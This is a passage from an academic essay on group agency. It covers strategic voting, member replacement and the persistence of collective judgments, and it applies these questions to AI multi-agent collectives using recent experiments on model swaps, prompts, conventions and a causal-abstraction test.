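To check the last row, suppose B cares about the tenure decision and C about the teaching. Under the premise-based procedure, B votes against both premises and C sincerely votes that the candidate is a poor researcher, so the research premise fails and the candidate is turned down. Under the conclusion-based procedure, A and C vote for tenure and outvote B. Moen correctly observes that the judgments of mixed committees like this one will be consistent, but that doesn't make the two procedures equivalent.

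The earlier calculations about replacing members assumed sincere votes, so a successor with exactly the same opinions left the group's judgment unchanged. If members vote strategically, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure, B and C care about the premises, and someone replaces B who has the same opinions but cares more about the tenure decision. The committee would now turn the candidate down. If every member cares only about the conclusion, everyone who rejects it votes against all the premises, so the premise-based procedure gives the same results as a direct vote.

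However, Moen's argument concerns how the group arrives at its judgment. The university sends the same rejection letter whether or not B's vote on the research was sincere. An insincere vote is another way of realizing the committee's decision, so it is compatible with the claim that the decision caused the letter. Insincere voting does count against List and Pettit's separate view that a group with a procedure for avoiding contradictions controls its own judgments.

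### Setting the agenda

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that individuals also steer a group by choosing what it votes on. If B sets the agenda and lists only the question of tenure, the group rejects the candidate. If B lists the premises and uses the premise-based procedure, and everyone votes sincerely, the candidate gets tenure. Moen says we can explain either result as B's doing. B cared about the tenure decision in the first case and about the candidate's research in the second.

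An explanation that fits either result is weak unless we have independent evidence of what B wanted, such as an email to a colleague the day before. Moen also grants that the person who sets the agenda may decline on principle to use this power, but adds that their choice would still crucially affect the outcome. This is true, but in many organisations no current member makes that choice. If a bylaw from 1970 lists the questions that a tenure committee must answer, the person who controlled the agenda may have retired decades ago.

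Moen cites a 2007 theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List on whether a group can prevent its members from voting strategically. The theorem concerns agendas whose questions depend on one another. It assumes that the voting rule accepts any consistent opinions and always produces complete, consistent judgments, and that the result never moves in the opposite direction to a change in the votes. If nobody can ever alter the result by voting insincerely, the rule must make one person a dictator.

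But members who could manipulate a rule may not want to. List and Pettit suggest that a group can either choose a procedure that suits what its members already care about or try to change what they care about, for instance by encouraging colleagues to approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen replies that a procedure chosen to suit the members just gives them what they wanted. The approval of colleagues would help only if members know one another's sincere opinions, want one another's approval, and give it for honesty. In the tenure example, two of the three members vote strategically, so they are unlikely to reproach each other. According to Moen, List and Pettit themselves have trouble seeing how to give people the right preferences.

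Moen's assumptions are demanding too. In the tenure example, the members know how many others support each proposition and care much more about some propositions than others. That may describe a party caucus quite well, but it is less plausible for a court whose judges must publish reasons and defend them for years. Moen argues from examples and theorems, but how often committee members misreport their opinions is an empirical question.

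### A party that denies what its members believe

Moen also thinks strategic voting can make a group impossible to understand as an agent. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes several ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *intentional stance*, we ask what a rational agent with the system's beliefs and goals would do, as most people do when they play chess against a computer. From the *physical stance*, we look at the parts. In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen gives the example of a key that no longer works on a wet keyboard, which we explain by the keyboard's parts and not by the computer's goals. For a group, Moen takes the parts to be its members.

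Suppose a political party has three members, A, B and C, who all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support cutting emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts would not harm the economy, and that cuts would not intolerably restrict individual liberty. A accepts all three. B thinks cuts would harm the economy, C thinks they would restrict liberty too much, and both want above all to stop the party from supporting cuts. B and C therefore vote against every premise. The party now denies, by two votes to one, that emissions cause global warming, although none of its members does.

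If B had known C's opinions, a single insincere vote on liberty would have been enough to stop the policy, and the party would have accepted the climate science. Moen therefore assumes that the members do not know exactly what the others think.

Here the individualist explanation is clearly better. The evidence was available to everyone, so the party's error makes little sense until we learn what B and C wanted. The individualist explanation could also cover why the party goes on denying the science for decades, if each new member comes to oppose cuts for some reason. But a lobbyist can use the party's official position to predict how it will respond to next year's climate bill, without interviewing anybody. Moen would accept this, since he thinks group agency can be a useful fiction. International relations theorists, for example, commonly model states as agents with beliefs and desires,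 but he says they usually don't regard states as real agents. List and Spiekermann take one of their examples of non-reductive explanation from the same field, so the practice of its theorists does not settle who is right.

Moen's deeper reason for preferring the individual level is that the comparison with mind and brain fails, because a neuron has no preferred outcome and cannot withhold information to get one. This real difference matters for prediction, because people change how they vote when the procedure changes. But it does not show that a group's judgment has no effects. Showing that would require the exclusion principle or something like it, and Moen relies instead on a principle of parsimony, on which we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behavior.

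### Real but redundant

A less radical individualist can accept that group agents exist but deny that they add anything. In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Kurt Sylvan attacks List and Pettit's claim that we can't easily reduce facts about group agents to facts about individuals. List and Pettit point out that a group must often believe things that few of its members personally believe. Sylvan replies that the group's belief may still depend in a simple way on the members' attitudes to the same proposition, if we count attitudes weaker than personal belief.

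For example, a director may privately think that closing the plant is a mistake but be willing to let the closure stand as the company's decision. We might say that the company's intention consists of enough directors having this weaker attitude. Sylvan develops a simple theory of this general kind and says that such theories are popular among philosophers who write about joint belief, but that List and Pettit never discuss them.

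An account like this can neatly explain why the attitude persists. The company still intended to close the plant in December because each newcomer to the board, on learning of the resolution, let it stand, which didn't require agreeing with it. The explanation involves only individuals and their attitudes, and it also applies to the imaginary judges who kept a ten-year rule that most of them disliked.

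But some cases don't fit this theory. Suppose a board votes on three premises on a Friday afternoon, and its bylaws say that a conclusion follows automatically if all three pass. They do, but the members go home without working this out, and the secretary writes down the conclusion on Monday. If the company reached its decision on Friday, it held a judgment over the weekend while nobody had even a weak attitude to the conclusion. A defender of redundancy could say that the company had not yet decided, or that the members' acceptance of the bylaws is enough. The second answer seems better, but it gives up the idea that made the theory simple, which was that the company's judgment depends only on attitudes to the same proposition.

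Sylvan also argues that List and Pettit are either wrong or saying something uncontroversial when they claim that we cannot predict group attitudes from facts about the members. The example of the three judges supports this, and strategic voting only means that we also need to know what the members care about.

List and Pettit can reply that the list also includes the procedure, but an individual's acceptance of a procedure is also a fact about an individual. The remaining disagreement is largely about which facts count as facts about individuals.

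### How the group's influence gets carried out

In *Causation and responsibility* (2015), Horia Tarnovanu worries that group agents would overdetermine effects that their members already cause, and argues that those who treat groups as relatively independent agents have no coherent account of how groups affect the world. In *Causal Issues for Non-Redundant Realism*, Tarnovanu also raises the problem of measuring a group's contribution separately from that of its members, and finds the paradoxes of judgment aggregation inconclusive as a defence.

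The overdetermination worry is Kim's, and List and Menzies's reply about the two marksmen applies here too. The demand for a measure is newer. If a builder pays £10,000 after a five-to-four ruling, nobody can say how many pounds are due to the ruling and how many to the votes. But we often can't divide an effect among its causes. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, and no percentage of it is due to the spark. Being unable to assign shares would be a problem for someone who thinks the group adds a separate force to what its members do, but List and Pettit don't think of it that way.

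*Mapping higher-level causal efficacy* (2021) recommends a different strategy, called mapping, in which critics grant that group agents are causes in their own right and then chart how individuals and background structures carry out this causal role. Arguing only about whether groups are causes leaves that process unexplained.

A complete account of who did what in the plant closure need not favor individualists, who hope it would leave nothing for the company itself to have done. Someone acts at each step. The board might vote in March, the secretary record the vote, an accountant remove a line from the budget, and a manager let a contract lapse. But a complete account would also include the fact that the accountant and the manager consulted the resolution and would have acted differently if the board had rescinded it. Such an account would still reveal cases in which a single determined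 manager did everything and the resolution was a formality.

Mapping is especially useful for explaining why an attitude persists. For each person who leaves, we can ask why the successor continued. The successor may have shared the predecessor's opinion, obeyed a document, or wanted to be paid.

### Members from a common pool

If successors share their predecessors' opinions, a group's judgment can persist even when nobody considers the group's earlier decisions. Suppose a council of 101 members decides by majority vote whether to accept a proposition p. The members are a random sample of a large population in which 60% of people accept p, and everyone votes sincerely. On average, about 61 members will accept p, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority against p needs 51 votes, so it occurs only when support falls about two standard deviations or more below the average. The council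 therefore accepts p about 98% of the time.

If all 101 members leave and 101 others are selected at random, the new council also accepts p about 98% of the time, whatever the old one decided. The table shows how a newly selected group's chance of accepting p depends on the population and the group's size.

| Share of the population that accepts p | Group of 9 | Group of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
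| 55% | 62% | 84% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 70% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

In this case, the council still accepts p partly because of the pool its members are drawn from and partly because of its voting rule. If only 40% of the population accepted p, the council would reject it about 98% of the time. If the council needed a two-thirds majority, or 68 votes, it would accept p only about 8% of the time, and if one randomly chosen member decided alone, it would accept p 60% of the time. The council's earlier judgment does not help explain the new one. It may have caused other things, such as the signing of a contract, but the new members would have voted the same way if their predecessors had rejected p, or if there had never been a council before.

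Councils from this population regularly accept p no matter which people make up the 60%, and most people in the pool never sit on the council. The regularity is therefore robust to changes in its individual-level realization. By List and Spiekermann's criterion, it would seem to need a non-reductive explanation, even though the pool consists only of individuals with opinions, which appears to favor individualists. The explanation is a fact about the population, which List would call an aggregate attitude. A regularity can therefore meet their criterion without any group agent, much as prices in Pettit's market return to the same level because all the traders want to make money. A group whose members were all copies of one AI model would be an extreme case, since its pool would contain almost no variety.

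### Popular and unpopular judgments

To find out whether the group's earlier judgment matters, we should look at judgments that the pool does not favor. Suppose the council rejects p, as it does about 2% of the time. This rejection will almost certainly disappear when the members are replaced if only the pool and the rule matter, but it may last if newcomers defer to the council's earlier decision.

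A small change to the model shows how much deference this takes. Each newcomer now has some chance of voting for whatever the council last decided, and otherwise votes according to their own opinion. All 101 members are replaced at once, and 60% of the population still accepts p.

| Chance that a newcomer defers | Council that accepted p still accepts it | Council that rejected p still rejects it |
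|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 21% |
| 20% | More than 99.9% | 66% |
| 30% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

An unpopular judgment is about 33 times as likely to survive if newcomers defer a fifth of the time as it is if they never defer, so its survival is strong evidence of deference. The survival of a popular judgment is almost no evidence either way, because popular judgments nearly always survive whether or not newcomers defer.

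We could also compare two councils with the same pool and the same rule that have made opposite decisions. If they hold the same view after all their members have been replaced, the pool probably explains it. If they still disagree, the cause must be their earlier decisions or something connected with them, such as documents or habits that only one council has. To test the rule, we would keep the members and change the majority they need. If the pool explains the view, a council's judgment will also follow public opinion as soon as it has enough new members.

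Individualists can accept all of this, and they are right that deference is a disposition of individuals. The model needs no further ingredient. But the newcomers are disposed to follow whatever the council decided, so we can't predict their votes from their opinions and deference without also knowing that decision. An individualist may describe the decision as a record of how 101 people once voted, but it makes no difference to the newcomers whether the vote was 51 to 50 or 90 to 11, or who was on which side. In List and Menzies's terms, the council's decision is then a better candidate for the difference-maker than the exact record of votes.

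By December the intention to close the plant was unpopular in this way, so the directors' own opinions about the plant cannot explain why the company still intended to close it. We would also have to mention that they were willing to let the March resolution stand, or that nobody called another vote on it.

Real groups rarely select their members at random. People who want to change a group's judgment often try to change who gets selected instead of persuading the current members, as President Trump did when he promised to choose justices who opposed abortion. If a company's chair recommends only candidates who support the chair's plans, the company's policy may survive the replacement of every other director, and the chair's choice of successors may best explain why. To test that explanation, we would need to know which candidates the chair passed over.

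## What is changed when an AI collective gets a new model, prompt or number of agents?

The operator of an AI collective has even more influence over it than a chair who chooses every new director has over a board. An AI collective is a group of AI agents that work together under some organisation. Most of these agents run on language models, which are programs that produce text. By editing a line or two in a settings file, the operator can switch every agent to a different model, rewrite the agents' instructions, or increase the number of agents from five to fifty.

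All three changes may do more than swap one member for another, although they look like member substitutions. A new model may replace every member at once, a new prompt may change what the collective is trying to do, and extra agents may reduce how much thinking each member can do.

### The parts of an AI collective

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what text it produces. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with tools such as web search, a memory, and a way of choosing its next action based on everything that has happened so far. A system of agents also has a shared environment, a pattern of communication and a coordination policy. The policy determines how to combine the agents' outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule the others, whether memory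 lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop.

Suppose the company that closed its plant hands its steel buying over to five agents. Three look for offers, one checks the suppliers' accounts, and a coordinator reads the others' reports and places the order. All five run on the same model. Each has a prompt, a text describing the agent's job that the model receives before it starts work. The five prompts also contain the same sentence, an instruction to keep three months' stock of steel at the lowest possible cost. Every agent can read a log of past orders.

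| Part | In the steel-buying collective | Nearest human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One model behind all five agents | The population that supplies a group's members | One change affects every member |
| An agent's own prompt and memory | "Check the suppliers' accounts", and notes on past checks | A member's role and experience | The operator can copy, edit or erase them |
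| The agents' outputs on a question | Which offer each agent recommends | The profile | The same agent may answer differently on a second run |
| Shared instructions | Keep three months' stock at the lowest cost | A charter or a standing resolution | The text is also part of every member's prompt |
| Shared memory | The log of past orders | Minutes and accounts | The agents may have no other memory of earlier work |
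| Pattern of communication | Everyone reports to the coordinator | Committees and reporting lines | The software can make other contacts impossible |
| Combining step | The coordinator chooses an offer | The aggregation rule | It may be one agent's judgment and not a fixed rule |

A change of weights fits the idea of member substitution least well, because agents on one model have far more in common than ten directors do. These agents can still disagree, because they have different prompts and memories and because a model's output is usually partly random.

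The combining step is often not an aggregation rule in the earlier sense. Kim and colleagues compare four kinds of system. In an independent system, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without a vote. In a centralised system, they report to a coordinator. In a decentralised system, they debate with one another. A hybrid system has a coordinator and some direct contact between the other agents.

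A collective that votes can run into the discursive dilemma, as a court can. Roth raised a different problem about domineering chairs, which also applies to a collective whose coordinator can overrule everyone. If the coordinator's judgment explains every order of steel, we may not need to credit the collective with a goal.

### Agents made of agents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats companies and AI systems as two examples of non-human agents. He even suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people and procedures rather than on electronics, as a robot does. Both kinds of agent have to combine information from different sources, revise their beliefs when circumstances change, and stay reasonably consistent as a whole.

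In a long note, List says that a company's attitudes supervene on those of the people who make it up. People typically only design and operate an AI system such as a driverless car or trading program, so its attitudes do not supervene on theirs, although their decisions influence it. He also observes that research on multi-agent systems has focused more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole system is an agent.

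An AI collective stands in both relations, since its operator only influences it but its agents make it up, much as directors, managers and workers make up a company. So the exclusion argument applies to it with agents in place of people. If the five agents' outputs, given the company's bank account and the suppliers' websites, were enough to cause an order for 200 tonnes of steel, it is unclear what the collective's goal contributed. List and Menzies's reply also applies, provided the collective would still have placed the order if its agents had produced other combinations of outputs.

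*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agents by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Of the eight resulting combinations, Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. Fourie classes a corporation as a non-human collective, and treats its legal agency as conventional and its moral agency as contested.

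By these definitions, the five steel buyers are also a non-human collective. But companies get their conventional status from statutes such as Canada's Business Corporations Act, and an AI collective can't acquire that status just by being organised like a company. Fourie's two controversial combinations are the legal and the moral agency of individual non-human agents, which are the kinds a single AI system would have. An AI collective can therefore belong to a better established category than any of its members, which suggests that the category was designed with human members in mind.

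### Replacing every member at once

A council that replaces its members from a common pool still draws on the same population, whereas a new model changes the population that an AI collective's members come from. The members of a board of directors are never copies of one another, but AI agents may be interacting with copies of themselves, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out. The paper uses causal abstraction, a test of whether a simple causal model faithfully captures a detailed one.

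Suppose a collective decides by majority vote whether to accept a proposition. Each agent accepts it 55% of the time on the old model and 45% of the time on the new one. Apart from this leaning, the agents vote independently. We can compare restarting every agent on the old model with moving every agent to the new one.

| Chance that the collective's judgment stays the same | 1 agent | 9 agents | 101 agents |
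|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent restarts on the old model | 50.5% | 53% | 74% |
| Every agent moves to the new model | 49.5% | 47% | 26% |

A large collective's attitudes are more stable than a small one's when its members are replaced with fresh copies of themselves, but less stable when it gets a new model, because voting averages out the agents' random differences and magnifies any leaning they share. If the operator moved the agents to the new model one at a time, the collective would tend to accept the proposition until about half of them had moved.

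If the copies did not vary at all, all 101 agents would vote the same way, and the collective would be exactly as stable as a single agent.

### What makes an agent the same member?

An operator who changes the model normally keeps the prompts and memories, so it is not obvious whether the agent that checks the suppliers' accounts is a new member or the old member with new opinions.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of an agent's character depends on its prompt and how much on its memory. The researchers put 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B, in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent had a fixed prompt describing its personality and a memory that it wrote itself. In a separate world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly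 authoritarian personality. They saved copies of the agents at intervals, swapped prompts or memories between the copies, and gave the copies a battery of personality tests.

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved its scores about 60% of the way from its usual results to the authoritarian's. Giving it the authoritarian's prompt moved them almost as far. The two effects overlap, because an agent's prompt influences what it writes in its memory. The researchers also restarted a running world with two agents' memories and conversation histories swapped, and from its next turn each agent behaved like the one whose history it now had. These results come from twenty ordinary agents but only one authoritarian, and a less extreme character might give a different figure.

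Giving the steel buyers a new model may not replace them as completely as appointing five strangers would, because the log and the agents' private notes could preserve much of how they used to work. If the operator also erases the notes, the change is closer to a complete replacement. A report that a collective "survived a change of model" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also covers what happened to the memories.

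Alisch and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no task, so they measured personality and patterns of contact, not a collective goal.

### When a prompt changes the goal

A change of prompt may alter the members, the goal or both. Consider three edits to the prompts of the steel buyers.

1. The operator tells the agent that checks accounts to distrust suppliers less than five years old. This changes one member's opinions.
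2. The operator replaces "at the lowest possible cost" with "with the lowest possible emissions" in the shared sentence. This resembles a new resolution by a board. A collective that went on buying the cheapest steel would not be showing robustness, but failing to update its goal.
3. The operator tells all five agents that they are cautious and hate running out of stock. This reads like a description of five new members. But the collective may now keep four months' stock, as it would if the operator had changed the target.

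The third edit shows that we can't always tell from the wording of a prompt whether it changes the members or the goal. It is safer to look at what the collective does afterwards.

A goal also depends partly on the model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose firm tells it to "get a good deal", but which may also aim to help the agent on the other side of the sale. How it weighs these aims depends on its instructions and training. A new model with different training may bargain harder under the same prompt, so the operator can change the goal by replacing only the model.

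Even a seemingly harmless edit can alter how agents behave. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed. In some versions, the researchers also asked each agent after every round which contribution was typical and which was right, and included its answers in its later prompts.

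Adding the questions raised average contributions with all four models, by between 0.58 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 1.39 points (Mistral-7B), although the questions did not ask anyone to give more. The researchers had added them partly to measure what the agents expected, and the measurement changed the agents' behaviour. Anyone who tries to find out what an AI collective intends by asking its members may have the same problem.

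Contributions and expectations belong to the individual agents in this game. The groups had no goal of their own that the edit could have preserved or removed.

### Conventions under different models

The best-known experiments comparing models are about conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used populations of 24 agents, and every agent in a population ran the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but no mention that the agent belonged to a population.

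Populations running on each of the four models came to agree on one letter. Three of the models reached agreement by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed. So a convention still formed when the model was changed and when the number of agents was increased eightfold.

But the preferred letters varied from model to model, and questioning agents one at a time did not always predict them. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, new agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, but agents that had failed twice favored it more strongly. Those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As these differences accumulated, populations tended to settle on M.

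Two models can therefore give the same answers before any interaction and still lead a population to different outcomes. An operator who compares the old and new models only on questions asked without prior interaction could miss this.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention. They started with a population that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The share needed depended on the letter and the model, and ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the less favoured letter even without dissenters. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

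These conventions are more like the prices in Pettit's market than like a company's intention. Each agent kept using the popular letter to score points, and nothing in the set-up required the population to want or decide anything. Ashery and colleagues say that their agents had no incentive to reach a global consensus. The models they tested are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the thresholds may not apply to newer ones.

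Later work makes the results look less general. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents interacted through networks and remembered two, five or ten rounds. Half of the runs were down to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single one. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents that refused to change their opinions did not win over the rest. With one small model, making a tenth of the agents stubborn cut the rate of consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% but hardly moved the average opinion. One possible explanation for the difference is that Ashery and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching, which gave the agents a reason to follow a determined minority.

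Other researchers have compared models and also replaced the agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents running on the same model decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another. Each agent followed a one-sentence strategy it had written. Over ten generations of agents, giving increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined with GPT-4o, while groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. The agents changed in every generation, but the model stayed the same and seems to have determined the direction of the trend. The experiment measured cooperation, however, and a group can cooperate more without having any goal as a group.

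In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one of two agents that had developed a shared habit, which again is not a collective goal. Replacing the agent ended the habit if the reward for it had stopped, but the habit often re-formed with the newcomer while the reward continued.

Most of the other comparisons are between separate populations that used different models from the start. They show roughly what would have happened if a population had had other members, which is the kind of hypothetical replacement that List and Menzies's conditions require, but not what happens when the model changes in a collective that already has a log, habits and half-finished work.

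### More agents and other ways of organising them

Kim and colleagues varied the organisation of a group while keeping the task, tools and total computing budget the same. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on tasks that included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The table gives average success rates on two of the tasks.

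| Organisation | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% |
| Independent agents | About 55% | 17% |
| Centralised | 63% | 28% |
| Decentralised | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% |

Several agents did better than one at financial analysis because they could look at news, company filings and operations in parallel. The planning task had to be done one step at a time, and a team would use up its budget on messages about things a single agent could see at once. For example, it would assign one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory. The same models can therefore make a good or bad team depending on how they are coordinated, just as the same three judges can find a defendant liable or not depending on the procedure.

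The effect of replacing one agent depends on its position. In a web research task, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. A centralised team of Anthropic models succeeded 32% of the time when every agent used a strong model, and 42% of the time when the coordinator was weaker and the subordinates were strong. Similar mixing made centralised teams of OpenAI and Google models worse. With all three companies' models, strong subordinates mattered more than a strong coordinator. If that holds elsewhere, replacing only the coordinator would be a poor test of a collective's robustness.

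Adding agents might seem to be the simplest change, since it draws more members from the same model. Kim and colleagues tried teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The amount of work grew faster than the number of agents. The researchers fitted the number of turns T that a team of n agents needed with the formula

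T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Every team had the same total budget, so each member of a larger team had less left for its own reasoning. An operator who doubles the number of agents without raising the budget therefore also makes each member less capable. To change only the number of agents, the operator has to raise the budget by a larger proportion than the number of agents.

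Adding agents can also change how they influence one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in games where individual and common interests conflict. When agents copied the highest-earning strategies, large groups tended to end up with poor results for everyone. A model could also do well in ordinary tests and still produce strategies that undermined cooperation among many copies of itself.

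Kim and colleagues measured success at a task, which is closer to a collective goal than a convention is, since each team at least had something to achieve. But the researchers assigned the task. A high success rate shows that the team often reached the assigned goal, perhaps because one member did most of the work. A team that failed at planning may have pursued its goal throughout and run out of budget.

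### When the new model is like the old one

If a new model gives the same answers as the old one, the operator has replaced every member but left the profile unchanged, so the collective's judgment will stay the same.

Suppose the old and new models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they give the same answer to 68% of the questions (64% that both get right and 4% that both get wrong). If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every question. So if a collective keeps 68% of its judgments after a change of model, that is no more agreement than we would expect from two unrelated models that are both fairly accurate. If it keeps all of them, the new model may just be very similar to the old one.

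Mixed teams give some indirect evidence of how far models share their mistakes. If models from different companies made independent errors, a team that mixed them should be able to correct many of those errors. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams, some with models from different companies, on the web research task. The decentralised ones succeeded only about 2 percentage points more often than teams that used a single strong model, and most of this gain seems to have come from the stronger model in the mix. The centralised ones did worse by an average of 12.6 points.

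We would expect this if the models tended to fail on the same questions. But it is weak evidence of that, because many of the teams combined a strong model with a weak one, and agents that debate can talk one another into a mistake. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that this happens even when every agent runs on the same model. With four of the eight models tested, populations reliably came to agree confidently on false claims, however the experimenters connected the agents.

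The same experiments show that models with similar names can behave differently in groups. Populations on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model came to believe false claims, but populations on the 3-billion-weight version did not. In Alisch and colleagues' simulated world, agents on Meta's Llama 4 Scout formed networks of contacts broadly like those of agents on Qwen3.5, even though another company makes Qwen3.5. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air had more contacts and kept more lasting partners. An operator therefore can't judge how large a change of model is from who made the two models.

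Two models can also produce a similar pattern by different means. In Muralidharan and colleagues' game, agents on Mistral-7B adjusted their contributions mainly towards what they had said was right. They gave about 0.66 points more in the next round for each point they fell short of this, compared with 0.13 for each point they fell short of what they thought typical. Agents on Llama 3.1 adjusted more towards what they thought typical, with 0.33 points for this and 0.17 for what they had said was right. If a group switched from one of these models to the other and its contributions stayed the same, those contributions would have a new realizer as well as new contributors.

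*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between agents and people. Cooperation developed in populations of agents as it does in groups of human players, but the individual agents varied less than people do, or in different ways, and responded differently to their neighbours. This is a better example of multiple realization than replacing a model with one that answers every question the same way. But the level of cooperation is an aggregate, like an opinion poll result, and nobody in these games had to act on it on the population's behalf.

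The steel buyers have a goal that they act on together, and it would probably survive a switch to a very different model. Every agent's prompt would still contain the instruction to keep three months' stock at the lowest cost, and any competent model could follow it.

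## What test would separate a group-level cause from a shared instruction?

Suppose the steel buyers get a new model and still keep three months' stock. All five agents may be following the sentence the operator put in their prompts. Or the old and new models may be so alike that either would have kept about three months' stock without instruction. Or the agents may have settled on a target together and be acting on it. The goal stays the same after the change of model in all three cases, but the group's own decision keeps it in place only in the third.

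Replacing more members would test only whether the goal persists. To find out whether the stock depends on the goal, an experimenter also has to vary the goal independently of the instruction and the model.

People who repair a badly performing collective have a similar problem. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which change made a failing group of AI agents work, and studies the question in controlled artificial settings.

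### Two causal models of one group

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a general test of whether we can treat a group as a single agent. On their behavioural approach, a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The test compares two causal models of the same system. The low-level model includes the members and their decisions, and the high-level model replaces them with one agent.

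Each model has two layers. Object variables represent things that happen, such as a rise in the price of steel or an order for 200 tonnes. Mechanism variables describe how each of these depends on its causes. The mechanism behind an agent's order is its decision rule, for example "buy when the price falls below £500 a tonne". With both layers, we can ask how an agent's rule would change if something else in the world worked differently.

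A decision-maker counts as an agent with a certain goal if its rule is always the one that serves the goal best, however the other mechanisms are set. This definition is too easy to satisfy, because anything counts as an agent with a goal that every outcome serves equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if at least one change in the other mechanisms would make it respond differently to the same inputs.

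They connect the two models in four steps.

1. *Align the variables.* Each high-level variable corresponds to one or more low-level variables. No low-level variable can belong to two high-level ones, but some may belong to none.
2. *Translate the values.* A rule τ converts low-level values into high-level ones, for example by adding up five agents' purchases.
3. *Translate the interventions.* A rule ω converts a change in the members' mechanisms into a change in the group's. If the operator cuts each agent's spending limit, ω gives the new limit for the group.
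4. *Check consistency.* We can make a change in the low-level model and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities.

If V stands for the low-level object variables, V\* for the high-level ones, and do(i) for making the change i, the consistency condition is

P(τ(V) | do(i)) = P(V\* | do(ω(i))).

It must hold for every change that ω can translate, and when nobody changes anything. The high-level model is a *strong* abstraction if every possible high-level change has a low-level change that brings it about.

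### The actor and the critic

The test helps resolve a puzzle about a common design for systems that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Another part, the actor, takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor aims only to follow the critic, so neither is trying to get the reward, yet the whole system seems to be.

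*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a difficulty that Paul Christiano raised for diagrams of such systems. A reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. The paper answers that a correct detailed diagram has two agents, and that a coarser diagram with one reward-seeking agent is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues say that an argument for the coarser diagram's accuracy was missing, and they supply one.

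Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. The left button leads to state B 20% of the time and the right one 90% of the time. Otherwise, the system ends up in state A. A reward follows 10% of the time in state A and 60% in state B.

- For the left button, an accurate critic predicts a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.
- For the right button, it predicts 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55, so the actor presses right.

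If somebody swaps the rewards, so that A gives a reward 60% of the time and B 10%, the predictions become 0.50 for left and 0.15 for right, and the actor presses left. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

The proof assumes that the critic has adjusted to the new rewards. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained system that has stopped learning generally won't adapt this way. The proof also doesn't cover replacing the critic, which has no counterpart in the one-agent model. If someone installed a critic that always overrated the left button, the actor would press left whatever the rewards were. So a group can pass the test for changes in its circumstances even though it would not survive a member substitution.

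### When members do not adapt

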